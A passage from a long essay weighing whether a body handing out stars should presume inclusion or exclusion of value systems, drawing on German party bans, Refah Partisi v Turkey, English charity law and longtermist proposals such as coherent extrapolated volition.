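Political parties and religions resemble the community that wants a star more than drugs or defendants do. A state that bans a party or denies a church tax relief is judging what its members believe and intend, and public money is often at stake. Germany lets parties compete and collect state funds unless somebody proves they are working against the constitution. England and Wales require a religious body to show that it benefits the public before it can register as a charity.

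### What Germany requires before a ban

Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, allows the Federal Constitutional Court to ban parties that seek to undermine or abolish the "free democratic basic order", which the court takes to mean human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. The court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017) call a ban "the sharpest weapon, albeit a double-edged one". The constitution's drafters remembered how the Nazis had used elections on their way to destroying a democracy, and lawyers call the drafters' approach militant democracy. The philosopher John Rawls later discussed the same problem as the question of tolerating the intolerant.

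Tageblatt's *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026) explains that in Germany only the federal government and the two chambers of parliament, the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, can apply to ban a party. Six of the eight judges must then vote against the party.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017) sets out what an applicant must prove to have a party banned. The party's aims, or its adherents' behaviour, must be directed against the basic order. Leaders' statements count as the party's own, but ordinary members' statements count only if they reflect a basic tendency in the party or the party has adopted them. The party must also pursue its aims actively and systematically, because a ban is not a means of outlawing opinions. There must also be "specific and weighty indications" that the party could possibly succeed, a requirement the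 court calls potentiality. The court does not have to find a concrete danger, so it can ban a party well before the party is close to power.

### Why the court did not ban the NPD

The far-right National Democratic Party of Germany (NPD) survived two attempts to ban it. Theil (2017), in *A Vote of Confidence for the German Democratic Order*, explains that the first, begun in 2001, failed mainly because the intelligence services had informants in the party's upper ranks. If paid agents help to run a party, a court cannot easily tell which statements are the party's own. Four of the seven judges wanted to continue, two short of the six needed. Observers placed inside the star community could spoil the evidence in the same way if they rose high enough to help write its rules.

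The Bundesrat applied again for a ban in 2013, after the authorities had withdrawn their informants from the leadership. In January 2017 the judges unanimously found that the NPD wanted to replace the constitutional system with an authoritarian state for ethnic Germans and was working systematically towards that end. They still refused to ban the party, because it had no prospect of succeeding. It had fewer than 6,000 members and a single seat in the European Parliament, and in more than fifty years it had never gained a lasting place in a state parliament.

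The 2017 test changed the court's doctrine. When the court banned the Communist Party of Germany (KPD) in 1956, it held that it could ban a party even if the party had no prospect of success in the foreseeable future. The KPD had won only 2.2 per cent of the vote in 1953, so it might well have escaped a ban under the 2017 test.

Potentiality would be a poor test for requests for a star. The court could leave the NPD alone because the party was too weak to carry out its plans, but a share of the future would give a weak claimant the power it lacked. The judgment mentions a place where the far right did have local power, the tiny village of Jamel in north-eastern Germany. The court treated Jamel as a special case that showed little about the rest of the country, but a community with its own star would have no larger country around it.

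### Taking away the money

Later in 2017, parliament amended the constitution to let the court cut off a party's state funding without banning the party. The government and both chambers asked the court to do this to the NPD in 2019, according to DW's *Top German court strips financing of extreme-right party*. The party had renamed itself Die Heimat ("The Homeland") by 23 January 2024, when the court excluded it from funding for six years in the first ruling of its kind.

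The Federal Constitutional Court's *The party Die Heimat (previously NPD) is excluded from state funding* (2024) describes the tests for banning a party and for ending its state funding as largely the same. Both require the state to prove that the party has hostile aims and is taking planned action to achieve them, but only a ban also requires that the party have a chance of success. Parliament dropped that condition from the funding test, which made it possible to exclude from funding a party that the court had refused to ban.

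The judges reasoned that the constitution entitles parties to equal treatment only as far as they respect basic democratic principles. Voters who supported Die Heimat kept their own political rights, even though the party had less money. A deciding body could similarly let the community's members keep their way of life without requiring others to supply the means to spread it.

The ruling had little practical effect on Die Heimat. The BBC's *German court ban on state funding for Heimat seen as model* (2024) notes that the party had already lost its right to subsidies after winning only 0.1 per cent of the vote in the 2021 federal election, although the decision also ended its tax breaks. It had received public money until 2020, three years after the court found that it wanted to abolish the constitutional order. The presumption in favour of parties had therefore led to a small wrongful inclusion.

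The NPD's decline also suggests that the court was right to think it harmless as an organisation. Its membership had fallen to 3,199 by the end of 2020. But a party's decline is weak evidence that its ideas are losing support, since its voters may have moved to a stronger party.

### A party too large to dismiss

Alternative for Germany (AfD), an anti-immigration party founded in 2013, has the power that the NPD lacked. By early December 2026 it led national opinion polls. It had won September's election in the eastern state of Saxony-Anhalt but was three seats short of a majority, according to Chronicle.lu's *Germany's AfD in push to appoint 1st-ever state premier in Saxony-Anhalt* (2026). The state parliament was due to vote on 8 December on whether to make the AfD's Ulrich Siegmund premier.

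The Constitutional Court was sure of the NPD's aims but not convinced that the party had the power to achieve them, whereas the main dispute over the AfD is about its aims. The domestic intelligence agency classified the AfD as confirmed right-wing extremist in May 2025, according to a 2026 paper from the Landtag Niedersachsen, the parliament of Lower Saxony. In February 2026 a Cologne court ordered the agency not to use that label while the AfD's legal challenge continues, according to Daily Sabah's *German court bars intelligence agency from labeling AfD as extremist* (2026). This provisional order does not decide whether the Constitutional Court could ban the party.

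Lawyers disagree about how a case to ban the AfD would end. A group of experts examined the party's programmes, its motions in parliament and its officials' statements, and rated the chances of a ban as good, according to Abendzeitung's *Gutachten* (2026). In August at least 1,051 jurists called for proceedings to begin at once (n-tv, *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD*, 2026). But Hans-Jürgen Papier, a former president of the Constitutional Court, said in September that a ban had no chance (n-tv, *Ex-Verfassungsgerichtspräsident fordert Ende der AfD-Verbotsdebatte*, 2026). Koch, in *Parteiverbot und „politisches Ermessen“ am Beispiel der AfD* (2026), thinks nobody can predict the outcome with certainty.

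Nobody had applied for a ban on the AfD by early December. Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot* reports that Chancellor Friedrich Merz calls the hurdles very high, and that Boris Rhein, the premier of Hesse, warns that a case could take years and still fail. Cem Özdemir and Boris Pistorius, two senior politicians from other parties, want proceedings that focus on four eastern state branches. Their proposal would spare moderate members elsewhere, but it would require judges to decide where one value system ends and another begins. In a May poll, 47 per cent of Germans opposed a ban and 38 per cent supported one.

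Waiting to seek a ban is also risky. Deutschlandfunk's *Tausende bei Demos für AfD-Verbotsverfahren* (2026) reports that in October the sociologist Gerald Knaus counted three votes still missing for the Bundesrat to apply for a ban on the AfD. State governments cast those votes, so a party that wins states also gains influence over whether anyone takes it to court. The court would not ban the NPD while it was weak, but a party that has become strong may be able to stop the case from starting. If a presumption of inclusion stands until objectors rebut it, the claimant must not be able to outvote them.

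### Acting before a party can govern alone

The European Court of Human Rights considered the question of timing in *Refah Partisi v Turkey* (2003). Refah, the Islamist Welfare Party, won about a fifth of the vote in 1995, more than any other party. In 1996 it formed a coalition with a secular party, and its leader, Necmettin Erbakan, became prime minister. The coalition fell in June 1997. In January 1998, Turkey's Constitutional Court dissolved Refah, seized its assets and barred Erbakan and several colleagues from party politics for five years.

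The European Court unanimously upheld Refah's dissolution. It asked whether there was plausible evidence of a sufficiently imminent risk to democracy, whether the leaders' words and acts could fairly count as the party's, and whether together they gave a clear picture of a society incompatible with democracy. It held that a state may act before a party has taken power and begun to build such a society. Refah seemed close enough to taking power, because one poll had suggested it might win 67 per cent of the vote within a few years.

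On paper, the European test is stricter than the German one about timing, since "sufficiently imminent" requires more than a possibility of success. The judges were less strict about evidence. Islamic law was not part of Refah's official programme, and the party had not tried to introduce it during a year in coalition government. The court relied mainly on speeches, some several years old, by Erbakan and other members. In one, Erbakan said that Refah would certainly bring in its "just order" and asked whether the change would be peaceful or bloody.

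Critics mainly object that this was too little evidence of what the party would have done. It had needed a secular partner to govern, and it was already out of office when Turkey dissolved it, so the danger was hardly imminent. The court answered that parties may hide their real aims until it is too late. Some do, but if any moderate programme might be a disguise, an innocent party cannot defend itself by pointing to its own.

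One of the court's objections also applies to the star. Erbakan had proposed that citizens live under the law of the religious community they chose. The judges thought this would end the state's role as guarantor of everyone's rights and bind people to their religion's rules. Dividing the galaxy so that each community lives by its own law would be a similar plan on a much larger scale. Distance would help communities leave one another in peace, but it would also make it harder for a child born under the founder's law to appeal to anyone outside the community.

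The ban did not keep Refah's politicians out of power. Former members, including Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, founded the Justice and Development Party (AKP), which presented itself as conservative and pro-European and won the election of November 2002, before the European Court gave its final judgment. They may have changed their minds, or only learned what not to say in public. In 2008 six of Turkey's eleven constitutional judges voted to ban the AKP, one fewer than the law required, and the court halved its state funding for a year instead. Defenders of the Refah ruling can point to the power Erdoğan has since gathered as proof that the fear was reasonable. But the court had feared religious law, and if it was right about the danger for the wrong reason, its test is not much use for identifying dangerous parties in future.

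### Must a church prove that it does good?

Charities in England and Wales receive tax relief, so the law requires their purposes to benefit the public. The Charities Act 2006 barred any presumption that a particular kind of purpose does so. Ministers said this removed an old advantage for charities for religion, education and the relief of poverty, which would now have to show a benefit as other charities did.

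Lawyers still disagree about whether there had been any presumption for the law to remove. Those who think there was can cite *Thornton v Howe* (1862), about a trust to publish the writings of Joanna Southcott, a prophet who had announced that she would give birth to a new messiah. The judge thought her foolish and deluded but held that the trust's purpose was charitable. He would have refused only if her teaching had undermined all religion and morality, a test very close to a presumption of inclusion.

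Sceptics of the presumption can cite *Gilmour v Coats* (1949), in which the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, denied charitable status to a convent of nuns who never left it. The nuns' supporters argued that their prayers helped everyone, but the judges replied that no court could establish this from evidence. In 2008 the legal scholar Jeffrey Hackney argued that the supposed presumption had never existed. In 2011 a tribunal hearing a case about private schools largely agreed about education, because earlier judges had simply recognised that ordinary schooling is useful.

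The disagreement is hard to settle because a judge who presumes that churches do good and a judge who believes it from experience will approve nearly all the same churches, differing only over unfamiliar groups. The nuns' case also shows that "public benefit" requires much more than harmlessness. Nobody thought the nuns did any harm, yet they failed the test, and so would a community that wanted to use its star for a ten-thousand-year chant.

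### The Preston Down Trust

The first serious test of the new law for a religion involved the Preston Down Trust, which ran meeting halls in Devon for the Plymouth Brethren Christian Church. Members of the church, often called the Exclusive Brethren, keep apart from outsiders and do not eat with them. In June 2012 the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, refused to register the trust because it was not satisfied that outsiders had enough access to the services or gained enough from the Brethren's way of life. A court had accepted a similar Brethren trust as charitable in 1981, but the Commission did not think this settled the matter.

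The trust appealed, and many members of Parliament took its side. Former Brethren told the Commission that under the church's discipline, members could shun people who broke its rules or left, and families could lose contact. The Brethren disputed much of this but admitted some past mistakes. This evidence was much like the evidence about the star community.

The two parties paused the appeal and negotiated instead of settling every disputed claim. The Commission registered the trust in January 2014, after the trust had adopted a new governing document. The document commits the Brethren to discipline people fairly and with compassion, look after children's welfare, and let families stay in touch with relatives who leave. The Commission concluded that the earlier practices had caused harm, but that the trust would benefit the public if it followed the new terms. Other Brethren halls then registered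 on the same basis.

So a group did change its rules to qualify under a presumption of exclusion. It kept its belief in separation but gave up some of the ways it had enforced that belief. The star community might do the same, for example by promising that anyone can leave, without giving up what it wanted the star for. But outsiders would find it harder to check whether the community kept its promise. The Commission can investigate a Devon meeting hall within weeks if former members complain that nothing has changed, and some former members have remained doubtful.

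Private schools reacted in a similar way. In 2009 the Commission found that two of the first five it assessed offered too little to people who could not afford the fees, and both later passed after promising more free or cheaper places. Die Heimat, by contrast, changed its name, which the Constitutional Court said was an attempt to escape stigma without really changing its position. Complying would have required a more fundamental change from Die Heimat than from the schools, because it could not have accepted equal citizenship without giving up its central aim.

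### How often do states exclude, and who pays?

German authorities have asked the Constitutional Court to ban five organisations in 75 years, and it has banned two, the neo-Nazi Socialist Reich Party in 1952 and the Communist Party (KPD) in 1956. In 1994 it rejected applications against two small far-right groups because they did not qualify as parties. Ministers then banned both under the ordinary law on associations, which gives groups less protection than parties have. Turkey's Constitutional Court has dissolved about two dozen parties since the 1960s, and the European Court of Human Rights has found most of the bans it reviewed unjustified.

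Both countries formally presume that parties may take part, so the presumption cannot explain the difference between their figures. In Turkey a single prosecutor could start a case to ban a party, whereas in Germany the government or a majority in one of the chambers has to do so. German politicians have good reasons to hesitate, since a failed application embarrasses them and may help the party. The low German figure therefore partly reflects how rarely anyone applies for a ban, and it is weak evidence of how many parties are hostile to democracy.

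The rules also vary with what a group stands to lose.

| Measure | Who must prove the case | Must the group have a chance of success? | What exclusion costs the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party ban in Germany | The state | Yes | Its legal existence, and usually its property |
| Loss of party funding in Germany | The state | No | Subsidies and tax breaks for six years |
| Party dissolution under the European Court's test | The state | Yes, and the risk must be imminent | Its legal existence |
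| Refusal to register a charity in England and Wales | The applicant | No | Tax relief and the status of a charity |

States require less proof to withhold help than to forbid an activity, so in effect they set separate defaults for separate benefits. They can do this without shifting the burden of proof. In Germany, for example, the state still had to prove its case against Die Heimat.

A party without subsidies can collect donations, and a church without tax relief can still hold services. But if one body controls all the stars, a community it refuses has nowhere else to go. Refusing a star would then have some of the force of a ban, even though it looks more like withholding money, and this strengthens the case for demanding strong proof before a refusal.

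Exclusion often harmed people whom the rules were not meant to stop. After the ban on the KPD, West German courts convicted thousands of people, many of whom had done nothing violent, for communist activities. Turkey repeatedly banned parties that represented the Kurdish minority. In England the Brethren could afford lawyers for a long dispute, but a poorer congregation with the same beliefs might have given up after the first refusal. Inclusion harmed people too. Brethren trusts had charitable status for decades while their members shunned relatives who left, and those relatives helped pay for that status through their taxes.

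## What is the case for presuming inclusion?

The simplest argument for presuming inclusion is that people are poor judges of what is abhorrent. In the 1650s the Puritan rulers of Massachusetts thought Quakers were a danger to religion and public order. They banished Quakers, and from 1659 to 1661 hanged four who had come back. A century later, Quakers were among the first to organise against slavery. In 1758 their main meeting in Philadelphia began to discipline members who bought or sold slaves, and nine of the twelve men who founded Britain's committee against the slave trade in 1787 were Quakers.

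Marriage between black and white Americans is a more recent example. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000, and thinks such marriages would have disgusted even most abolitionists. As late as 1959, a Virginia judge sentenced Richard and Mildred Loving to a year in prison for marrying, then suspended the sentence on condition that they leave the state for 25 years. Gallup found that 4 per cent of Americans approved of such marriages in 1958, and 94 per cent in 2021.

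In both cases the horror was sincere, widespread and mistaken. If the deciding body feels a similar horror at a community's marriages or rituals, it has less evidence against the community than it thinks.

But people have also tolerated things they should have stopped. Most societies that practised slavery thought it normal. Forethought suggests factory farming as a possible modern case. Factory farms did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 they slaughtered more than 70 billion land animals a year. If our descendants come to see this as an atrocity, our mistake will have been to tolerate too much.

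Doubt about one's own judgement does not by itself favour either default. Suppose the deciding body concludes that its investigators' reports are worthless. It must then assign every claimant the base-rate probability of being abhorrent, which was 5 per cent in the original example. The body should admit everyone if a wrongful inclusion is less than 19 times as bad as a wrongful exclusion, and refuse everyone if it is more than 19 times as bad.

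A defender of inclusion can reply that exclusion makes later mistakes harder to notice. Massachusetts was wrong about the Quakers and also about slavery, which it had legalised in 1641. If it had wiped out the Quakers, it would have lost some of the people who later helped to correct its mistake about slavery. This is a good reason to let unpopular groups live and argue among everyone else, but a weaker reason to give them a star 300 light-years away, where they and everyone else would not correct each other's mistakes.

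### What a small minority could buy

In Forethought's essay on convergence, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give a reason for inclusion that could hold even if most people had bad values. A minority, perhaps as few as one person in a million, might come to hold the right moral view and want to act on it, and trade could give that minority influence far out of proportion to its numbers. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this minority to a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. The collector owns a tiny part of the world's wealth but can buy most of the coins because few other people want them so much.

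Trade works best between views that MacAskill and Moorhouse call "resource-compatible", meaning that the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could build one society whose members are both blissful and wise. Rivals can also gain by settling different places. Most people might want a pleasant, familiar kind of life, while a small group wants as much happiness as possible. If the majority kept the Milky Way and the small group settled the other galaxies within reach, both would get nearly everything they wanted.

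A minority can trade only if it has something to offer. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that if few people hold power, the right moral view is less likely to have any supporters among them. They also expect that the correct view, if there is one, would seem very strange to most people. This is a particular problem for a presumption of exclusion, because it excludes value systems that nobody can vouch for.

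Suppose 5 of the 950 benign claimants in the original example have unusually good values. If they look like other benign claimants, each has an even chance of being cleared, and the chance that a presumption of exclusion keeps out all five is about 3 per cent. But if their ideas are so odd that each has only a one in ten chance of being cleared and otherwise gets an unclear report, that figure rises to 59 per cent, whereas a presumption of inclusion would admit all five.

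Even a minority that holds resources may not be free to use them. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that under majority rule, a majority could ban something it cares little about but a minority values highly. Suppose 900 people find a practice mildly distasteful and would each give up 1 unit of resources to end it, while 100 people value it at 50 units each. A vote would ban it by 900 to 100, and the minority would lose 5,000 units of value while the majority gained 900. If the minority could bargain, it would easily persuade the majority to allow the practice. A presumption of exclusion puts every minority at risk of such a ban if the majority decides what counts as benign.

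Some bans, however, protect people who take no part in the bargain. Opponents of slavery might have found it cheaper to pay slave owners than to fight them, and in 1833 the British Parliament set aside £20 million to compensate owners but gave nothing to the people they had enslaved. An arrangement that admits every value system and then relies on trade may likewise leave decent people paying cruel ones to stop, and a hostile claimant could exploit this by threatening worse cruelty.

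MacAskill and Moorhouse also see a limit to trade between groups that always want more. If two groups value each extra galaxy as much as the last, and neither minds waiting, each may do best by keeping its own share. Similar values can reduce the gains from trade further. Two people who both care about worship but serve different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, because no single act of worship satisfies both.

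In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), a defence of markets and democracy for the far future, Goldstein and Salib answer that this argument treats the total as fixed. One civilisation could specialise in propulsion and another in turning matter into computers. Both would benefit from trading, because each year of delay puts more galaxies out of reach as the universe expands. This shows that groups with insatiable wants can still trade, but trade would not let a small group buy out a large one. A group with 1 per cent of the resources would end up with roughly 1 per cent of a larger total.

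The minority might do somewhat better if many people have modest wants and sell their distant galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that if one person in a thousand is altruistic, altruists will make up roughly one in a hundred of those who still want more. That makes them worth including, but it also makes the value of including them depend heavily on how much they start with.

### Goods that everyone values a little

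People who always want more can still gain a great deal by cooperating if they share even a weak interest in the same thing. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. They value their own simulations a thousand times more than the shared good, and don't value anyone else's simulations. Without an agreement, they all simulate themselves. If they all agree to produce the shared good instead, each gets a million times as much of something they value a thousandth as much, so each is a thousand times better off.

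The essay calls such things moral public goods, because people want them to exist for moral reasons and benefit no matter who pays. In a second example, ten billion people together own $100 trillion. Each person values basic comforts at the square root of the dollars spent on them. Each dollar spent on a person's own simulations adds 0.025 for that person, and each dollar anyone spends on the shared good adds 5 × 10⁻¹² for everybody.

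| Who controls the money | Basic comforts | Own simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dictator | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people, acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people, acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

If all ten billion people contribute to the shared good, each dollar a person gives brings in $10 billion. That is worth 0.05 to that person, compared with 0.025 for a dollar spent on simulations of themselves. At least five billion people must take part for the shared good to be worth more than simulations. If a presumption of exclusion admitted 48 per cent of the ten billion, as it did with the 1,000 claimants, each dollar would bring in only $4.8 billion, worth 0.024, and everyone would go back to funding simulations. A presumption of inclusion would admit about 96 per cent, enough to keep the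 shared good worth more.

That result depends on numbers the essay chose for illustration. The essay calls it quite plausible that people will value private goods a few thousand or a few million times as much as shared ones, and only somewhat plausible that the ratio will reach billions. At a ratio of a million, halving a group of ten billion people would not change the outcome. The argument is therefore strong against giving the future to a small group, but it gives little reason to include any particular claimant whose claim is doubtful.

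It also assumes that people contribute. Everyone would prefer that others pay for the shared good, so the essay favours a government that many people control and that can tax them all, and warns against millions of independent states with no way to collect taxes. A community that wants a star under its own law, with no neighbours and no taxes, would add nothing to the common fund. Extra participants also wouldn't change total spending on the shared good if people spend fixed fractions of their wealth on each kind of good, as many seem to do today. And if private wants can be fully met at some fixed level of spending, a dictator could spend more on the shared good than a crowd would, because one person's private wants take less wealth to satisfy.

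The shared good might be worthless or cruel. The essay mentions that people could agree to fund excessive punishment of wrongdoers. According to the essay, such cases will probably matter less than the gains, because most people's values do not directly oppose one another. This may be less reassuring to someone who fears large amounts of suffering more than they hope for large amounts of happiness.

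### Keeping the future open

People who distrust every plan for an ideal society have another reason not to exclude rival value systems. MacAskill (2026), in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, observes that each generation's utopias look dystopian to later ones, and expects ours to look abhorrent too. He would aim for "viatopia", a society that can steer toward a good future without yet knowing what that future is. He formally defines it as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. He suggests that such a society would keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values and arrange public debate so that better arguments win.

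Permanently excluding a value system would close off some of those futures, and so would permanently giving it a star, because nobody else could then decide what happens there. MacAskill's provisional list also includes a very low risk of catastrophe. Viatopia is therefore a reason to avoid both permanent decisions, and to admit a claimant mainly when others can change the terms later.

David Mathers, commenting on MacAskill's essay, asks why people who are bad at describing utopia should be better at describing viatopia. One answer is that we can often recognise a useful intermediate step without knowing the destination, as when a teenager with no career plans stays in school. Wei Dai's objection is harder to answer. People disagree about which arguments are better, and Dai thinks most lack the ability or the philosophical training to reflect well on their values. If so, keeping every value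 system in the debate would keep the right answer available, but people might still not find it.

### A line nobody has reason to redraw

Exclusion can also start fights among people who might otherwise have cooperated. Suppose three equally strong factions would each get a third of the stars. Two of them could exclude the third and take half each. The third could then offer one of the winners 60 per cent to change sides, keeping 40 per cent for itself, and the newly excluded faction could respond with a better offer. No division is stable as long as any two factions can exclude the other. A rule that includes everyone would prevent this, if the factions kept to it.

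Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), would have a powerful AI system act where people's extrapolated values agree. It includes all living humans, partly to give people no motive to fight over how the process starts. Yudkowsky also thinks the programmers deserve no more votes than anyone else.

He tests the idea by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who are clever enough to build such a system and humble enough to fear their own mistakes. They consider what advice they would give an atheist American Jew doing the same work. He would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an. The most they could persuade him to do is include the whole world and let people's considered wishes decide. The programmers should follow that advice themselves, because they too may be making errors they cannot see.

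Yudkowsky accepts that the argument works only on people who think they might be wrong, and he sets aside projects run by people who simply want to rule the world. But the argument gives rivals who hate each other's values a reason to agree on a rule before either knows who will have the power to apply it.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, describes "everyone now alive" as a Schelling point, an option people can settle on because it stands out. It includes young children and tribes who have never heard of AI because ignoring living people for being powerless seems unfair, their relatives might object, and leaving them out would make the boundary of the group less simple. Animals and the dead are outside the group, but they cannot withdraw their support, and living people who care about them can use their own influence on their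 behalf.

An unsigned comment on Arbital's page denies that any line stands out so clearly. A rich person might want weight to follow present influence, a traditionalist might include everyone who has ever lived, and a parent of many children might include future generations. Counting everyone equally would also take influence away from the researchers, investors and officials who now have it, giving them a reason to fight. The comment is right that people could agree on something other than equality, but "everyone alive" has an advantage over a list of approved value systems because people can check who is alive without first agreeing about morality.

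The argument that inclusion reduces the motive to fight is weaker for small claimants. A community of 40,000 cannot start a war over one star, so a body that cared only about peace could safely refuse its claim. Defenders of the argument would have to say that the refusal makes larger groups fear they could be next. The line that is supposed to include everyone also leaves out the children who would be born around the star, because they are not yet alive.

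CEV also counts people's wishes without giving each of them a share. Yudkowsky rejects letting everyone have their own wish as a starting point, because a common process could still lead to a division later, while a division might be impossible to undo. He worries in particular about infants, whose present wishes do not include growing into adults. He would also require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. A community could therefore have its wishes fully counted and still lose its star because enough people strongly objected.

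Even so, Arbital's proposal has a safeguard in case inclusion goes badly wrong. Suppose that, after full reflection, 90 per cent of humanity would happily create artificial people and hurt them. The people who had contributed to the project would then get a single vote for or against the result, cast according to their own considered wishes. If they rejected it, the system would start again, leaving out any part of anyone's wishes that would disregard other people if it had unchecked power. If they rejected the second result too, the system would shut down. The proposal therefore presumes inclusion, with a narrow exception for people who would exclude everyone else and so cannot fairly complain about being excluded.

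Presuming inclusion also makes it harder for officials to abuse their power. If claimants must prove themselves benign, officials can keep out a rival just by never being satisfied, as the FDA official who blocked heart drugs did. Presuming inclusion instead requires officials to make a case that the rival is abhorrent, which others can check. This protection is limited, as Turkey's many party bans show, and officials can still favour a cruel ally by failing to investigate.

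### Does liberty include a star?

Liberal philosophers often place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict someone's freedom. Feinberg's *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle* applies this presumption against coercion to laws about sex between consenting adults in private. Such acts have no essential connection with social harm, and the participants have usually accepted any risk to themselves. If other people might take offence, a law against public lewdness is enough.

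Gerald Gaus, another American philosopher, supported a similar presumption with an example from Stanley Benn. Alan is sitting on a public beach, splitting pebbles. Betty may ask what he is doing, but he owes her no justification, whereas she owes him one if she stops him. *How not to argue for the presumption of liberty* objects that the example shows only something trivial, because only liberty is at stake in it. If all that mattered were leaving the beach undisturbed, the same method would produce a presumption against splitting pebbles.

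A contributor to Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2018) doubts that any society treats liberty in general as its default, though some strongly protect particular liberties. The freedom to believe in a founder's law, or to practise it with willing adults, is a good candidate for such protection. Sole control of a star is a much larger claim, like Alan asking to own the beach for ever, keep Betty off it and raise children there who could not leave.

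Feinberg's presumption does not clearly cover the community's request for a star. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* explains that he equated liberty with the absence of legal coercion and focused on criminal law. Declining to give someone a star is not a criminal penalty. A libertarian might appeal instead to *Liberty, Presumption of*, which calls the presumption of property a twin of the presumption of liberty. But a presumption of property protects what people already possess, and the community does not yet possess the star.

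Even if nobody else wanted the star, the deciding body might still have to turn the community's ships back by force. Such coercion needs a reason, so the presumption in favour of liberty supports letting adults travel there and live as they choose. It does not give them a similar claim to rule over people who never agreed to go, and the children's own liberty is a reason for inspection and a right to leave.

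### From votes to shares

The political scientist Robert Dahl came closest to a presumption of inclusion for political power. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he argued that a democracy must give full citizenship to all adults subject to its laws, except people passing through and those proved mentally incapable. He denied that existing citizens may decide for themselves whom to include, because a tiny ruling party could then call itself a democracy by declaring everyone else unfit. Groups without a vote have also had good reason to fear that voters would neglect their interests.

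A bad holder can do more damage with a star than with a vote. If 50 of 1,000 voters want to torture people, the other 950 outvote them. If each voter instead receives a star to govern as they like, those 50 can torture people on 50 stars. Dahl could presume that adults were fit to vote partly because each voter controls so little. His reasoning strongly supports giving the community a say in how the deciding body works. He also left children out of the electorate and expected adults to protect them, which outsiders fear the community will not do.

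In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that an intolerant sect, one that would deny freedom to others, has no right to complain if others restrict it, but that they may do so only when they reasonably believe that their own security or the institutions of liberty are in danger. He hoped that members of such a sect who lived under a just constitution would gradually come to value freedom. Rawls's position is more lenient than Arbital's fallback, which would leave out intolerant wishes even if they threatened no one.

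Rawls's condition appears to favour granting a remote community the star, because such a community would seldom endanger anyone else's security. But he was describing a sect whose members, including its children, live under the laws of a free society. They would lose the protection of those laws if they lived around their own star, along with the daily contact with outsiders that he hoped would change them. The community could keep its claim to tolerance by accepting a common constitution, but it would give up some of the independence it wanted.

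### Leaving it to markets and voters

Goldstein and Salib would avoid any general judgement about values. They favour clear property rights in space, even if whoever arrives first gets them initially, followed by trade, taxes and democratic control. Early owners need not stay dominant. Standard Oil, for example, once controlled most American oil refining, but competition and a government break-up ended its dominance. If a policy turns out badly, voters only have to notice and remove the people in charge, even if they did not predict the failure.

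Under this arrangement, nobody would have to show that their values were benign before buying a star. The state would punish harmful acts and tax harmful side effects, but buyers could otherwise use their property as they liked. This is close to a presumption of inclusion for anyone who can pay. Goldstein and Salib also argue that permanent lock-in requires a dominant institution with no military or economic rivals. A single body with the power to grant or refuse every star would be uncomfortably close to such an institution.

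They are similarly suspicious of two plans for steering the future. MacAskill's definition of viatopia, they say, might recommend letting a small virtuous group seize power if nothing else could lead to a society worth half as much as the best outcome. If the plan had a 20 per cent chance of working, and failure was worth nothing, its expected value would be 10 per cent of the best outcome. Ordinary liberal institutions that were certain to achieve 45 per cent would be far better, even though they fell short of half. A deciding body that tried to admit only the finest value systems could make the same mistake of giving up a good outcome for a small chance of a better one.

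The second plan is the "long reflection", a period, perhaps of centuries, in which people debate what a good future would be before they settle the stars. Goldstein and Salib object that an economy growing by 3 per cent a year would be more than 350 times as large after two centuries, so people would have to stop ordinary growth to prevent the changes they were still debating. While growth was stopped, every claimant would in effect face a presumption of exclusion. Goldstein and Salib would accept a version in which people, or even a superintelligent AI, proposed answers and tried to persuade everyone else, but had no special power to impose them.

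Markets do not weigh everyone's interests equally, however. Toby Ord, replying to a comment on MacAskill's essay, notes that a perfectly efficient market guarantees only that nobody can become better off without making someone worse off. An outcome that is wonderful for one person and miserable for eight billion can pass that test. Taxes can move money to poor people who are alive and can vote, but they cannot help a child who will be born around a privately owned star, beyond the reach of any tax authority. That child also cannot bid against the settlement's founder for the land.

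Democracies are also less able to correct abuses the farther away they happen, because news of a cruelty would take centuries to reach voters and their order to stop it would take centuries to get back. Goldstein and Salib imagine a hierarchy in which governments covering more worlds set looser rules, and some planets largely govern themselves. That could work well if even the loosest rules forbade torture and someone nearby enforced them.

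Their own proposals for AI voters show that some vetting of values may be hard to avoid. If AI systems could multiply cheaply and each copy had a vote, whoever could afford the most computers could buy elections. They suggest capping the AI share of the vote, limiting AI reproduction or requiring makers to give new AIs basic liberal values. The last proposal would set conditions on an agent's values before giving it any power. A liberal deciding body could make a similarly narrow demand of the star community, such as a promise to let people leave, without judging the rest of the founder's law.

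## What is the case for presuming exclusion?

The case for presuming exclusion starts from how much harm someone with bad values could do with even a small share of the future. Today a cruel regime with little land and money can hurt only a limited number of people. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by David Althaus and colleagues, classes only three authoritarian states as clearly run by fanatics. These are Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, which together have about 2 per cent of the world's people and 0.5 per cent of its economic output. But if fanatics held just 1 per cent of the reachable universe, they could cause suffering on an astronomical scale. One per cent of the Milky Way alone is at least a billion stars.

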